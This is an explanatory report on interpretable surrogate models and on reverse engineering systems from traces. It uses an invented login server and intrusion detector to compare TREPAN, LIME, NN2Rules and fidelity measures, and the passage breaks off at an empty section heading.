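# Surrogate models and reverse engineering from traces: two ways to make a black box readable

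## The two tasks and how they differ

A surrogate model is an interpretable model that an analyst fits to the outputs of a trained machine-learning predictor to describe that predictor. Reverse engineering from traces means inferring a readable account of a running system, such as a server or a network, from records of its behaviour. Both tasks begin with a black box, something whose outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot read. Both can produce the same sort of model, such as a small decision tree or a state diagram. They differ in what the finished model describes, and therefore in what an analyst has to check it against. The literature does not distinguish them very consistently, partly because several fields use "reverse engineering" for quite different work.

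### Basic terms

A predictor is a trained model that maps an input to an output, such as a program that marks files as malicious or harmless. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) writes it as a function b from a feature space to a target space, which takes a record with m feature values and returns a label. A system is software, a device or a network that acts over time and leaves traces. A trace is an ordered record of events, or of inputs and outputs, from one run. The order matters because systems often have memory. A server's reply to a wrong password may depend on what the same client sent a minute earlier, whereas a typical predictor always returns the same label for the same record.

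*Interpretable* has many definitions. In a workable one from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a model is interpretable to the extent that a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour "from its structure alone". Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the recognised examples. *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning for computer security by Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), adds automata, also called state machines, which consist of states and transitions between them labelled with events. None of these forms guarantees readability, since a decision tree with thousands of branches is as hard to follow as many neural networks.

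A post-hoc explainer describes the outputs of a finished predictor without changing it. The most common kind scores each input feature for its contribution to a prediction. Nadeem and colleagues also classify surrogate models as post-hoc, because an analyst builds them after the predictor exists. Here, the term covers only methods that return scores or examples, not those that return a second model that could replace the predictor.

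### A login server and its detector

An invented example will make the difference concrete. The specification of a login server requires it to lock an account after three failed logins. In practice the failure counter resets on reconnection. Somebody who guesses twice, disconnects, connects again and guesses twice more can carry on all night without triggering a lock. Two short traces show the fault:

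- connect, fail, fail, fail, lock
- connect, fail, fail, disconnect, connect, fail

Under the specification the second trace should end in a lock too, because it contains three failures. On the actual server it does not.

The server's owner also runs an intrusion detector, a predictor that a security team trained on the server's session logs. It takes three features (failures per connection, hour of the day and client type) and either raises an alert or does nothing.

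An analyst may want to know why the detector raised an alert at three in the morning. The answer is the combination of failures, hour and client type that triggers it. The owner, however, wants to know whether the lockout works. No description of the detector can settle that, because none of the three features counts failures across connections. A description of the server's lockout can leave out the hour and client type, since locking depends on neither.

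Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, give two formulas that show how small the formal difference between neighbouring tasks can be. Both formulas search a set of interpretable models, such as all decision trees of depth three, for the model w with the smallest average error S. To learn an interpretable model directly from labelled data, one minimises the average of

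S(w(x), y)

where x is a training record and y its true label. To fit a surrogate, one minimises the average of

S(w(x), b(x))

where b(x) is the black-box predictor's output for the same record. Only the second argument changes. With the login data, the first formula yields a tree that predicts which sessions were attacks, and the second a tree that predicts when the detector raises an alert. If the detector stays silent on the patient attacker who never guesses more than twice per connection, a good surrogate stays silent as well. A surrogate that raised an alert there would be a better detector and a worse description. Hence the two usual scores: accuracy, the share of inputs on which a model gives the true outcome, and fidelity, the share on which a surrogate gives the same output as its predictor.

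A model of the server needs the server's response in place of y or b(x). Its input x must be a sequence of events rather than a row of three feature values, because the response to the latest guess depends on the guesses and reconnections before it.

### The distinction in the security survey

Nadeem and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two tasks, which few authors do. In their account, surrogate learning extracts an interpretable model from a black-box model, while reverse engineering gives "insights into the input data", either by learning an interpretable model or by applying a post-hoc explainer.

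The definition is useful, but it does not fit its most common case very well. Nadeem and colleagues say that reverse engineering most often treats a live system as the black box, collects traces from it and learns an interpretable model from those traces. They describe the result as an explanation of the system. One of their examples is Fiterau and colleagues' study of servers that use Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS), an encryption protocol. Fiterau and colleagues looked for functional faults and departures from the standard in several implementations. They used protocol state fuzzing, which sends a server many sequences of messages, including improper ones, and infers a state machine from the replies. It is hard to see that as insight into data, because the messages were a means of finding out about the servers.

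If the login server's log contained only sessions with one or two failures, an analyst could summarise it perfectly without knowing what the server does at the third failure. Unlike a summary, a model of the server has to predict the server's behaviour on sequences that nobody has logged yet, and a further run of the server can refute those predictions.

In other cases the survey's wording fits better. Gulmezoglu and colleagues wanted to know which web requests leak side-channel information, meaning indirect signs of activity, such as the state of a processor's cache, that can reveal which sites a person visits. They collected these signals from different browsers, trained several predictors on them, and applied post-hoc explainers to find the leakiest requests. They were interested in the traces and their properties, and used the predictors only to study them. One of the explainers was LIME,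 which Burkart and Huber classify as a local surrogate because it fits a simple model to the predictor's behaviour around a single input. Researchers can therefore use a surrogate technique without being particularly interested in the predictor.

### Three places to draw the line

The most promising criterion is *what the model describes*. Two of the survey's cases fall fairly clearly on opposite sides of it. Mahdavifar and colleagues extracted rules that describe a neural network they had already trained, while the state machines of Fiterau and colleagues describe DTLS servers. But Mahdavifar and colleagues then put their rules into an expert system that classifies new malware and phishing attempts. In that role, a wrong verdict on a piece of malware is an error in the rules even when the neural network makes the same mistake, so the rules need a separate check of whether their verdicts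 are correct.

Outside security, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) draw a closely related distinction in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*. In model audit, one studies a predictor to learn about the predictor, while in scientific inference one studies it to learn about the real-world process behind the data. They insist that the two goals "must not be conflated". An auditor distrusts the predictor and checks it against known outcomes or legal norms, while a scientist has to trust it to some extent, since it is the source of the new information, and so should audit it first. An auditor may also care about inputs that never occur in practice, such as a client type at an hour when nobody has ever used it, but the scientist has no interest in the predictor's output there. The paper's statistical framework assumes independent records, and successive events in a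 trace are not independent, so the distinction applies to login servers more readily than the mathematics does.

The target can even change how an analyst should compute a score. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of calculating Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that went into it. The two methods condition differently on the features whose values are treated as known. Chen and colleagues argue that neither is better in general, and that the choice depends on whether the analyst wants to be true to the model or to the data. One method did better in their credit risk example, and the other did better in their biological discovery example.

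A second candidate, how the analyst obtains the evidence, does not separate the two tasks. Surrogates can be learned from queries, since a predictor will answer any input, but reverse engineering can use queries as well as logs. Cao and colleagues, in another of the survey's examples, learned an automaton from the network traffic of a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that runs software in units called pods) to spot misbehaving pods. Fiterau and colleagues sent chosen messages to their servers. Nadeem and colleagues rightly count both as reverse engineering, because both models describe running systems.

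Queries can also be used to build surrogates. L\* is an algorithm that learns a state machine by asking a "teacher" whether it accepts particular sequences and whether a proposed machine is correct. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, a predictor that reads sequences, as the teacher. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) briefly explains the difficulty with this. Checking one sequence is trivial, but checking whether a whole machine matches the network is generally intractable. Weiss and colleagues instead compared the machine with a simplified version of the network built from its internal activations. The same kind of algorithm could be run against a login server, but because the target here is a predictor, the resulting state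 machine is a surrogate in this report's terminology.

What an analyst can find out still depends heavily on access. Guidotti and colleagues mention the question of whether the analyst can query the black box at will or has only a fixed set of decision records, but they set it aside for lack of literature. Access affects how hard either task is, but it is not a difference between them.

The last possible criterion, *who uses the result*, cannot sort many cases, partly because researchers often did not say whom the result was for. Nadeem and colleagues separate the model user, for example an analyst who has to act on an alert, from the model designer, who builds and verifies the predictor. They place reverse engineering among the methods that assist users, but surrogates can assist users too. The rules of Mahdavifar and colleagues, for instance, went to security analysts. DeepAID, another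 method in the survey, fits a surrogate automaton to an anomaly detector on the assumption that the same person is both user and designer. Nadeem and colleagues list two reverse-engineering works, the DTLS study and the browser study, among those that leave the intended reader unspecified. Knowing the reader still helps in deciding how large or how technical the model should be.

Of the three, only the target distinguishes the two tasks, and that distinction is not always clear. A predictor in production usually runs alongside other software, which prepares its inputs and may suppress repeated alerts. A model fitted to the alerts that reach an analyst's screen describes the predictor and this software together, but it is easily mistaken for a surrogate of the predictor alone.

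### What other fields mean by "reverse engineering"

The survey by Guidotti and colleagues uses "reverse engineering" for the opposite task from the one it names in the security survey. In their usage, it means querying a black-box predictor with a set of records, collecting its answers, and training a comprehensible predictor on them. They call this reverse engineering because only the black box's input and output can be observed. It is surrogate extraction, which Nadeem and colleagues contrast with reverse engineering. A later encyclopedia-style entry by Pratesi and Guidotti, *Model-Specific vs Model-Agnostic Explainers*, widens the term to cover any explanation that comes from changing a predictor's input in a controlled way and observing the output, a definition that also includes most post-hoc explainers.

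Software engineers had defined reverse engineering much earlier. Elliot Chikofsky and James Cross published a taxonomy in *IEEE Software* in 1990. According to the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology*, they wanted to clear up confusion that conflicting uses had caused in conference papers and sales presentations. In the taxonomy, reverse engineering means analyzing a system to identify its components and their relationships and to represent it in another form or more abstractly. The analyst may well have the source code, so the system need not be a black box.

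The taxonomy also includes a subset called design recovery, in which the analyst combines observations of the system with domain knowledge and outside information. For the login server, traces can show that the counter resets on reconnection, but the analyst needs the specification to tell that this is a fault.

The newest use is in mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as studying a neural network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. It also cites Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. This method works from the network's weights and internal activations, which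 are unavailable to someone who can see only its inputs and outputs.

Reverse engineering a network differs from fitting a surrogate to it, as one small network shows. Researchers trained it on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face), and it learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which they understood only in retrospect. A surrogate that used ordinary clock arithmetic could match the network on every input and contain nothing about that method. It is less clear what would count as a finished description of the method. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

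From here on, *reverse engineering from traces* means only drawing inferences about a system from its recorded or provoked behaviour. *Surrogate extraction* means querying a predictor to train a readable model, even if practitioners call it something else. *Mechanistic interpretability* still means work on weights and activations.

### Telling which task is at hand

The terms will continue to mean different things in different papers and tools, so it is safer not to rely on them. A few questions are usually enough to tell the two tasks apart.

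- When the readable model gets a case wrong, what shows that it is wrong? If the answer is the detector's alert, the model is a surrogate. If it is the server's reply, the task is reverse engineering from traces. If it is the fact that the session was or was not an attack, the model is simply another detector.
- Which change would put the model out of date? Suppose the owner repairs the failure counter. Any state machine of the server is then obsolete, while a surrogate of the detector remains correct until somebody retrains the detector. Retraining the detector has the reverse effect.
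- Could the answer be present in the inputs at all? The detector has no feature that links one connection to the next, so no amount of work on it will reveal the reset. If the question concerns reconnections, the analyst needs traces that keep them, in order.
- Can the analyst send new inputs, or only read old records? This decides which methods are available for either task. With the log alone, the reset may never show up, because it takes a client that fails, reconnects and fails again. With permission to test the server, anyone can produce that sequence in a minute.

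## Extracting a surrogate from a trained predictor

To fit a surrogate, the analyst chooses a class I of readable models, such as decision trees with at most fifteen tests, and looks for the member w\* that disagrees least with the predictor b over a set of inputs x₁ to xₙ:

w\* = argmin over w in I of (1/n) · Σ S(w(xᵢ), b(xᵢ))

If the error measure S equals 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 when they match, the model with the smallest sum has the highest fidelity. For predictors that return a number, such as a risk score, Burkart and Huber mention the squared difference as a common choice.

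The formula does not specify how large the models in I may be or where the inputs come from. Both choices can matter more than the fitting algorithm. Fidelity is an average over the chosen inputs, so a tree that fails on every night-time session can still score very well if nearly all the inputs are daytime sessions.

### From logged sessions to a rule

The login detector is simple enough to work through by hand, with invented figures. The example uses 1,000 sessions from the server's log, which the security team has already labelled as attacks or harmless. Each session is a single connection from a client, which is a browser, a mobile app or a script.

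The analyst sets the team's labels aside and runs the detector on all 1,000 sessions. It raises 55 alerts.

| Kind of session | Sessions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Three failures, midnight to six | 50 | 48 |
| Three failures, rest of the day | 30 | 3 |
| Fewer failures, midnight to six | 170 | 4 |
| Fewer failures, rest of the day | 750 | 0 |

Next the analyst chooses a model class and a size limit, here decision trees with at most two tests. A standard tree learner splits first on the number of failures, because that best separates sessions that trigger alerts from those that don't, and then splits the three-failure branch by hour. The tree amounts to one rule: *alert if the session has three failures and falls between midnight and six*. It agrees with the detector on 991 of the 1,000 sessions, a fidelity of 99.1%.

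That figure should be read against a high baseline, since a model that never raises an alert would score 94.5%. A rule with only the failure condition scores 96.7%. Adding the hour removes 24 of its 33 disagreements, which seems to justify a second condition.

With a looser size limit, the learner would have continued and used the client type to handle the last nine sessions. The analyst would then prune branches that remove very few disagreements, ideally after checking them on sessions not used for fitting.

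Suppose twelve of the 170 night-time sessions with fewer failures belong to the patient attacker. Neither the detector nor the rule flags them, so all twelve count as successes in the fidelity score.

The rule also contains the number three, which happens to be the lockout threshold in the server's specification. The rule describes only when the detector raises an alert, not how the server responds to a third failure, so this match does not confirm that the lockout works. The rule cannot show the reset on reconnection either, because each connection is a separate row in the analyst's data.

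### How TREPAN grows a tree

A tree learner that works from a fixed log has fewer examples in each branch as the tree gets deeper. In the example, the branch for three failures at night holds 50 sessions, of which only two came from the mobile app. The detector flagged neither. Perhaps it is less likely to flag app sessions, but two are too few to tell.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) addressed this problem with the TREPAN algorithm, which researchers still use as a baseline. TREPAN relies on a trained network's ability to label any input, including one that nobody has recorded. It passes the conditions on the path to a branch to an "oracle", which generates random inputs that satisfy them and labels these inputs with the network. The oracle draws each feature's values from a model of that feature's distribution in the training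 data, based on frequency counts for discrete features and a smoothed density estimate for continuous ones.

In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 examples before every split. The login branch has 50 real sessions, so it would need 950 artificial ones. If the app accounts for 30% of the log, about 285 of the artificial sessions would be app sessions, easily enough to answer the question.

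TREPAN also differs from most tree learners in the order in which it grows branches. Most finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN always expands the node n with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. After the first split in the login example, 8% of sessions reach the three-failure node. If the tree predicts an alert for all of them, it agrees with the detector on 51 out of 80, so f is about 0.029. The other node receives 92% of sessions but disagrees on only four, so f is 0.004. TREPAN would therefore work on the three-failure node first. The product is simply the share of all inputs on which the tree goes wrong at that node. With a tight size limit this order matters, because the tests go where there is most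 disagreement to remove.

Its third departure from standard practice is the *m-of-n test*, which is true when at least m of its n conditions are true. The two-condition login rule misses seven alerts. Suppose all seven came from scripts, and no other session in those two groups did. Then the single test "at least two of: three failures, midnight to six, script" matches the detector on 998 of the 1,000 sessions. A tree limited to one feature per test needs several nodes to express the same thing.

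Trying every possible combination would take too long, so TREPAN starts from the best single-feature test and extends it greedily. At each step it adds a condition and either keeps m the same or raises it by one. It scores the candidates by gain ratio, the measure of class separation that the widely used tree learner C4.5 applies to its splits. The same feature may not appear in two or more either-or tests on one path, because the oracle might then have to solve a hard logic problem to generate an input.

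TREPAN makes a node a leaf once it estimates with enough confidence that nearly all inputs reaching the node belong to one class. Craven and Shavlik set both tolerances to 0.05, which means roughly 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs share a class. They also capped every tree at 15 internal nodes. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), includes a pruning step and applies TREPAN to more kinds of predictor, including a network for controlling elevators.

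### The original results

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets of 303 to 20,000 examples, using networks with at most one hidden layer. For comparison, they trained C4.5 on the true labels. The accuracy and fidelity figures below are for test examples, and the node counts exclude leaves.

| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 nodes | TREPAN nodes |
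|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The trees extracted from the networks were more accurate than the trees learned from the data in all four cases, and the difference was significant in all but the promoter data. This is a little surprising, since the extracted trees were built without any true labels. A likely explanation is that the network had smoothed over some of the noise in the labels and could then supply as many further examples as TREPAN needed.

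The evidence on readability is weaker. Craven and Shavlik measured the size of the trees but did not test whether people understood them. Node counts also favour TREPAN, because one m-of-n test can list several conditions. When Craven and Shavlik counted each condition separately, TREPAN's trees were larger than C4.5's on three of the four data sets. On the fourth, protein-coding DNA, TREPAN used 36 conditions and C4.5 used 155.

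In the promoter row, the tree's fidelity is lower than its accuracy. That data set has only two classes, so one can work out how the errors overlap. The network was wrong on 9.4% of test examples, and the tree made the same mistake on only about 4% of test examples. Someone who used this tree to study the network's errors would have missed more than half of them.

### Where the inputs come from

The simplest source of inputs is the predictor's own training data. One baseline in *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) is a simplified TREPAN that relabels the training data with the network's outputs and makes no extra queries. Lal and Mithal measured how often this baseline and a decision tree they trained on the true labels each agreed with the network.

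On data about contraceptive use, relabelling raised fidelity from 82.0% to 93.6%. On census income data it raised fidelity from 94.1% to 94.9%, and on nursery admissions it made no difference. The contraception network was the least accurate of the four, at about 65%, so replacing the true labels with its outputs changed the largest share of them. When a predictor is nearly always right, a tree trained on the true labels is already a decent surrogate.

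Active sampling generates new inputs while the surrogate is being built, in the places where more evidence would help. TREPAN's queries are an early version. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) also used active sampling to extract decision trees, a surrogate method cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020). Active sampling provides more data for branches that few examples reach, but the artificial inputs may be unrealistic. When TREPAN draws each feature from its own distribution, it can combine values that never occur together, such as a client type and an hour when nobody uses that client. Molnar and colleagues describe the same problem in methods that shuffle one feature at a time, where the predictor's outputs can mislead interpretation because its training data contained no such combinations.

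The detector will also return an answer for a single connection with seven failed logins, although the server locks the account after three. An auditor may still want to include such inputs, since someone might install the detector on a different server. But they don't help explain last night's alerts, and a surrogate with a fixed number of tests may waste one on them.

### Explaining one output at a time

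Everything so far describes a *global* surrogate, which is meant to hold for all the inputs of interest. A *local* surrogate has to match the predictor only near one chosen input x₀. In the objective, each term gets a weight π that shrinks with distance from x₀:

minimise Σ π(x₀, xᵢ) · S(w(xᵢ), b(xᵢ))

LIME, one of the explainers in the browser study, is the best-known local surrogate method. The rest of the procedure is much the same as for a global surrogate, but a very simple model may be enough because it only has to match the predictor near one input.

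Suppose the login detector raises an alert on a script that failed once at two in the morning. The alert goes away if the analyst changes the hour to eleven or the client to a browser. Raising the number of failures to three makes no difference, because the session already meets two of the three conditions in the m-of-n test. A local surrogate for this alert would show that hour and client type matter and failures do not. A surrogate for a browser session with three failures at two in the morning would show that failures matter.

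Both explanations are correct where they apply, but applying the first to the whole detector would wrongly suggest that the detector ignores failed logins, when the best global rule begins with them. The result also depends on what counts as "close", which is a fairly arbitrary decision for a feature like client type, where a script could be considered nearer to a browser or to a mobile app. Molnar and colleagues note that LIME has many extensions, some of which try to fix problems with the original method.

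### Reading the rules off the weights

An analyst who has the network itself can examine its units as well as sample its outputs. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, uses three older terms for the approaches. *Pedagogical* methods, such as TREPAN, use only inputs and outputs. *Decompositional* methods derive rules for each unit inside the network and combine them. *Eclectic* methods examine the units but write rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

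NN2Rules is decompositional. It works on networks whose inputs are all categorical, so numerical features have to be binned first. It mainly relies on how ReLU units behave. These are the most common kind of unit, and they output a weighted sum of their inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Within any region of the input space where the same units are on, the network is a linear function, and a rule can describe each region.

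Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a tiny network that classifies a tomato as ripe or unripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The network has two hidden units, n₁ and n₂, and its output is ripe if n₁ + n₂ − 1 is at least zero. For a red, medium tomato, both units output 1, so the expression equals 1 and the output is ripe. For a red, small tomato, both units output 0, so the expression equals −1 and the output is unripe. Every yellow tomato also gives −1. The complete rule list is therefore "ripe if red and medium, ripe if red and big, otherwise unripe".

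For larger networks, the algorithm starts with the first layer and finds the combinations of feature values that are enough to switch each unit on or off, whatever the other features are. It then works forward layer by layer, combining the rules of the units that feed into each new unit and discarding contradictory combinations, such as "red and yellow". The algorithm uses no sampling, and the full list of rules agrees with the network on every possible input by construction.

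The drawback is that the rule list can be very long. On the census income data, a network with only nine hidden units produced 12,802 rules for the positive class. The list is exact, but probably too long for anyone to read. To shorten it, Lal and Mithal also tried keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training record. This left 553 rules with a fidelity of 99.2%, still more than most people would read from beginning to end. The list is long partly because the algorithm has to consider features in a fixed order, which breaks some rules into several narrower ones.

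Shortening the list can also make it worse at reproducing the network's mistakes. On the nursery data, the shortened list kept 242 of 280 rules and matched the network on 98.5% of all test records, but on only 53.1% of those the network got wrong. The full list matched on all of them. The discarded rules were probably among the most useful for debugging the network.

Craven and Shavlik had already complained that methods for reading rules from weights usually produced rule sets too complex to understand. NN2Rules translates the network into rules rather than fitting a surrogate to its outputs, but the rules serve the same purpose as a surrogate, and the analyst can check them against the network in the same way. The final rules relate inputs to outputs and leave out the hidden units, so they are not a mechanistic account either.

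### Choosing between size and fidelity

The usual way to keep a surrogate readable is to fix a size limit in advance, as Craven and Shavlik did with their 15 nodes. But the right limit is hard to choose without knowing how much fidelity a slightly larger model would add. In the login example, a surrogate with no conditions has a fidelity of 94.5%, one with a single condition has 96.7%, and one with two has 99.1%. An analyst who sees all three figures can choose a limit sensibly instead of mostly guessing from one.

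*Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) automates this comparison by scoring each decision tree for "correctness", meaning agreement with the black box, and for explainability. Smaller trees score higher on explainability. Among trees of the same size, those that use features the user has marked as desirable score higher. In a benchmark about aircraft taxiing, for instance, time of day had a weight of 4 and cloud type a weight of 1.

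A tree is *Pareto-optimal* if no other tree improves one score without lowering the other. An earlier tool, Synplicate, is guaranteed to find every Pareto-optimal trade-off between the scores, but can take a very long time. Joshi and colleagues' tool, ALPO, guarantees only that no better tree exists within a fixed window just above a tree's two scores, though there may be a better one further away. ALPO first uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds trees node by node and concentrates on the more promising ones. It then passes each candidate to a logic solver, which either finds a better tree within the window or proves that there is none.

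Both tools had 20 minutes per problem and a limit of five internal nodes per tree. Of the four problems discussed in detail, Synplicate finished the two easier ones, and ALPO's search phase found eight of their twelve optimal trade-offs. Synplicate produced nothing in time on the two harder problems. ALPO returned at least four trees for each and verified two of them as locally optimal.

So the approach scales better than its predecessor, although the problems were still small. Three of the four black boxes were neural networks with 28 hidden units, and the fourth, the taxiing module, was itself a decision tree. The guarantees are looser than scores given to two or three decimal places suggest. In the taxiing case, the solver improved one tree's agreement from 0.916 to 0.918. The window that Joshi and colleagues report implies about 435 samples, so this gain is roughly one sample. Their guarantee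 only places the measured agreement within 0.25 of the true value, with 90% confidence. The list of trade-offs is still a good starting point, but an analyst should compare the leading candidates again on a larger set of fresh inputs.

### A small language model as the surrogate

A surrogate can also be a language model. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) train a small language model to reproduce a predictor's output and explain it in prose. Their predictor estimates how much taking advanced mathematics courses would raise a student's chance of enrolling in a four-year college.

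Pan and colleagues first break each estimate into a baseline, a contribution from each important characteristic, and an unexplained remainder. For one student the baseline was 0.2289. Attending a private school lowered it by 0.0463, low family income and status raised it by 0.0382, and after a few more terms the estimate came to 0.2150. A larger language model then writes this up in a paragraph using only those numbers and a short list of approved phrases. An automatic check rejects any paragraph whose figures do not add up. Finally, they fine-tune a model with about two billion active parameters on roughly 7,000 of these paragraphs. This smaller model runs on a laptop and needs only the student's characteristics as input.

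In simulations, Pan and colleagues first trained the small model on the true effects, and its estimates correlated with the truth at above 0.9. When they trained it on targets from a realistic predictor instead, the correlation fell to about 0.72, but the predictor's own estimates correlated with the truth at only about 0.65. They reasonably conclude that most of the error came from the predictor, and that training the small model had smoothed some of it away.

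For a surrogate, though, this smoothing is a defect, because it makes the small model's outputs differ more from the predictor's. On real data, where the small model was compared with the predictor itself, the correlation was 0.71. The predictor recommended against the courses for 34 of the 1,834 students in the test set, while the small model recommended them for everyone. The two still agreed on 98.1% of recommendations, the same score that any model that always recommends the courses would get.

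The explanations did much better on their own measures. The characteristic that the small model cited first matched the predictor's for about 81% of students, and 98.8% of its texts passed the automatic check. But at this stage the check compares the figures in the text with the small model's own breakdown, so an explanation with correct arithmetic can pass even if it describes an estimate that the predictor never made.

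It is also debatable whether this model is interpretable. Someone with the two-condition login rule can work out the answer for a session that nobody has tried yet, which is impossible with two billion parameters, and the text explains only one student at a time. The text may well be easier for a parent or school counsellor to read, but they would still have to run the predictor to find out what it returns for a particular student.

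## Testing a surrogate against its predictor

The standard test of a surrogate is fidelity, the share of inputs on which its output matches the predictor's. This score is harder to interpret than to compute, because it depends on how often the predictor gives each output and on which inputs the analyst used. It also does not show whether the two models reach their outputs in the same way.

### Fidelity and its baselines

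Suppose the security team has retrained the login detector, and the analyst has fitted a new two-test tree to it. On 1,000 fresh sessions, the detector and the tree each raise 100 alerts, but only 80 sessions trigger alerts from both.

| | Tree raises an alert | Tree stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alert | 80 | 20 |
| Detector stays silent | 20 | 880 |

The surrogate and the detector disagree on 40 of the 1,000 sessions, so fidelity is 96%. A rule that never raises an alert would agree with the detector on 900 sessions and score 90%. A rule that flagged 100 sessions at random would score about 82%, because neither it nor the detector would flag most sessions.

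It is more informative to say that the tree removes 60 of the silent rule's 100 disagreements, or that it reproduces 80% of the detector's alerts. If a colleague asks why the detector raised a particular alert, there is a one-in-five chance that the tree would not have raised it.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose a score that shows this. They treat the path to a leaf of the tree as the explanation for every input that reaches that leaf. The *consistency* of an explanation at one input is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same output from the predictor. Suppose the tree has a single alert leaf, "three failures, midnight to six", which holds 100 sessions, and the detector flags 80 of them. Consistency is then 80% for a flagged session and 20% for an unflagged one, which averages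 to 68% over the leaf. This is much lower than 96%, and it applies to the part of the tree that people will actually consult.

### When the inputs change

Now suppose that all 40 disagreements fall among the 50 sessions that came from scripts. The tree then matches the detector on every browser and mobile app session, but on only 10 of the 50 script sessions. The tree has no test for client type, and as long as scripts make up only 5% of traffic, the overall score barely shows the problem.

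If scripts grow to 30% of traffic, and both models treat each kind of session as before, fidelity becomes

0.70 × 100% + 0.30 × 20% = 76%

Neither model has changed. A rule that never raises an alert would now score between 77% and 82%, depending on how many of the shared alerts came from scripts. By this measure, the tree now does worse than that rule.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a general result of this kind. The theorem compares an explanation with a "ground-truth model", and one can apply it to a surrogate by counting the predictor's outputs as the truth. Let P be the usual distribution of inputs and A a region where the explanation is systematically wrong. The shifted distribution is a mixture:

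P′ = (1 − λ) · P + λ · P(· | A)

In other words, a fraction λ of the inputs now comes from A alone, and the rest arrive as before. Suppose the two models' average losses on P differ by at most ε₀, and the explanation's extra loss inside A averages at least δ. Then its extra loss on P′ is at least

λδ − ε₀

In the login example, ε₀ is 0.04 and δ is 0.8. Raising scripts from 5% to 30% of traffic requires a λ of about 0.26, so the theorem guarantees at least 17% disagreement, while the actual figure is 24%. The bound is loose because it allows for an explanation that is more accurate than the ground-truth model on some inputs, which cannot happen when the predictor's own outputs are the truth.

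Li concludes that no single simplified explanation stays faithful under every distribution, and recommends building a set of them. The first part is right, but the proof is a short averaging argument that assumes there is a region of inputs where the explanation fails. It doesn't show how likely inputs are to shift into that region. A surrogate with a known weakness on scripts may be adequate for a server that will never accept them. Dasgupta and colleagues make a similar point about an animal recogniser, whose explanations might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Faithfulness may therefore need reassessing in each new setting.

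An analyst can do part of this in advance by measuring fidelity for each group of inputs and recalculating the average for plausible future mixtures. Small groups make the result less certain. The 95% margin of error is about 1 percentage point for the overall fidelity of 96%, but about 11 points for the 20% fidelity on scripts.

### The conflict between fidelity and accuracy

If the true outcomes are available, a surrogate's accuracy can be measured as well as its agreement with the predictor. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, revives Zhou's 2004 argument against combining the two scores.

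A surrogate that matches its predictor improves both its fidelity and its accuracy when the predictor is right. When the predictor is wrong, the surrogate can match the predictor or the truth, but not both. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

With two classes, one can work out how far the scores can come apart. Suppose the predictor is wrong on 5% of inputs and the surrogate disagrees with it on 4%. Each disagreement either corrects one of the predictor's mistakes or adds a new one, so

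surrogate error = 5% + 4% − 2 × (share of inputs where the predictor is wrong and the surrogate disagrees)

The surrogate's error is 1% if every disagreement corrects a mistake and 9% if none does. The surrogate beats the predictor only if more than half of the disagreements are corrections.

Both extremes have a fidelity of 96%, but the surrogate with 1% error reproduces only a fifth of the predictor's mistakes, while the one with 9% error reproduces all of them. The less accurate surrogate is therefore more useful for finding flaws in the predictor.

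Zhou saw two coherent goals for rule extraction. One is to extract rules *using* a neural network, which helps to train an interpretable model that will replace it. The rules should then be scored on accuracy, and fidelity doesn't matter. The other is to extract rules *for* a neural network that will stay in use, and these should be scored on fidelity. Bewley agrees that no compromise between the two is sensible, and adds that in the second case a surrogate that generalises better than its predictor is "an actively bad result", because it may hide the predictor's limitations.

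Bewley also calls accuracy irrelevant and misleading when the predictor will stay in use. That seems right about what the fitting algorithm should optimise, but it goes a little too far as advice on testing. An analyst with true labels can find the predictor's mistakes and measure fidelity on those alone. On the nursery data, this test showed that the shortened NN2Rules list reproduced its network's errors poorly.

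### Same outputs, different steps

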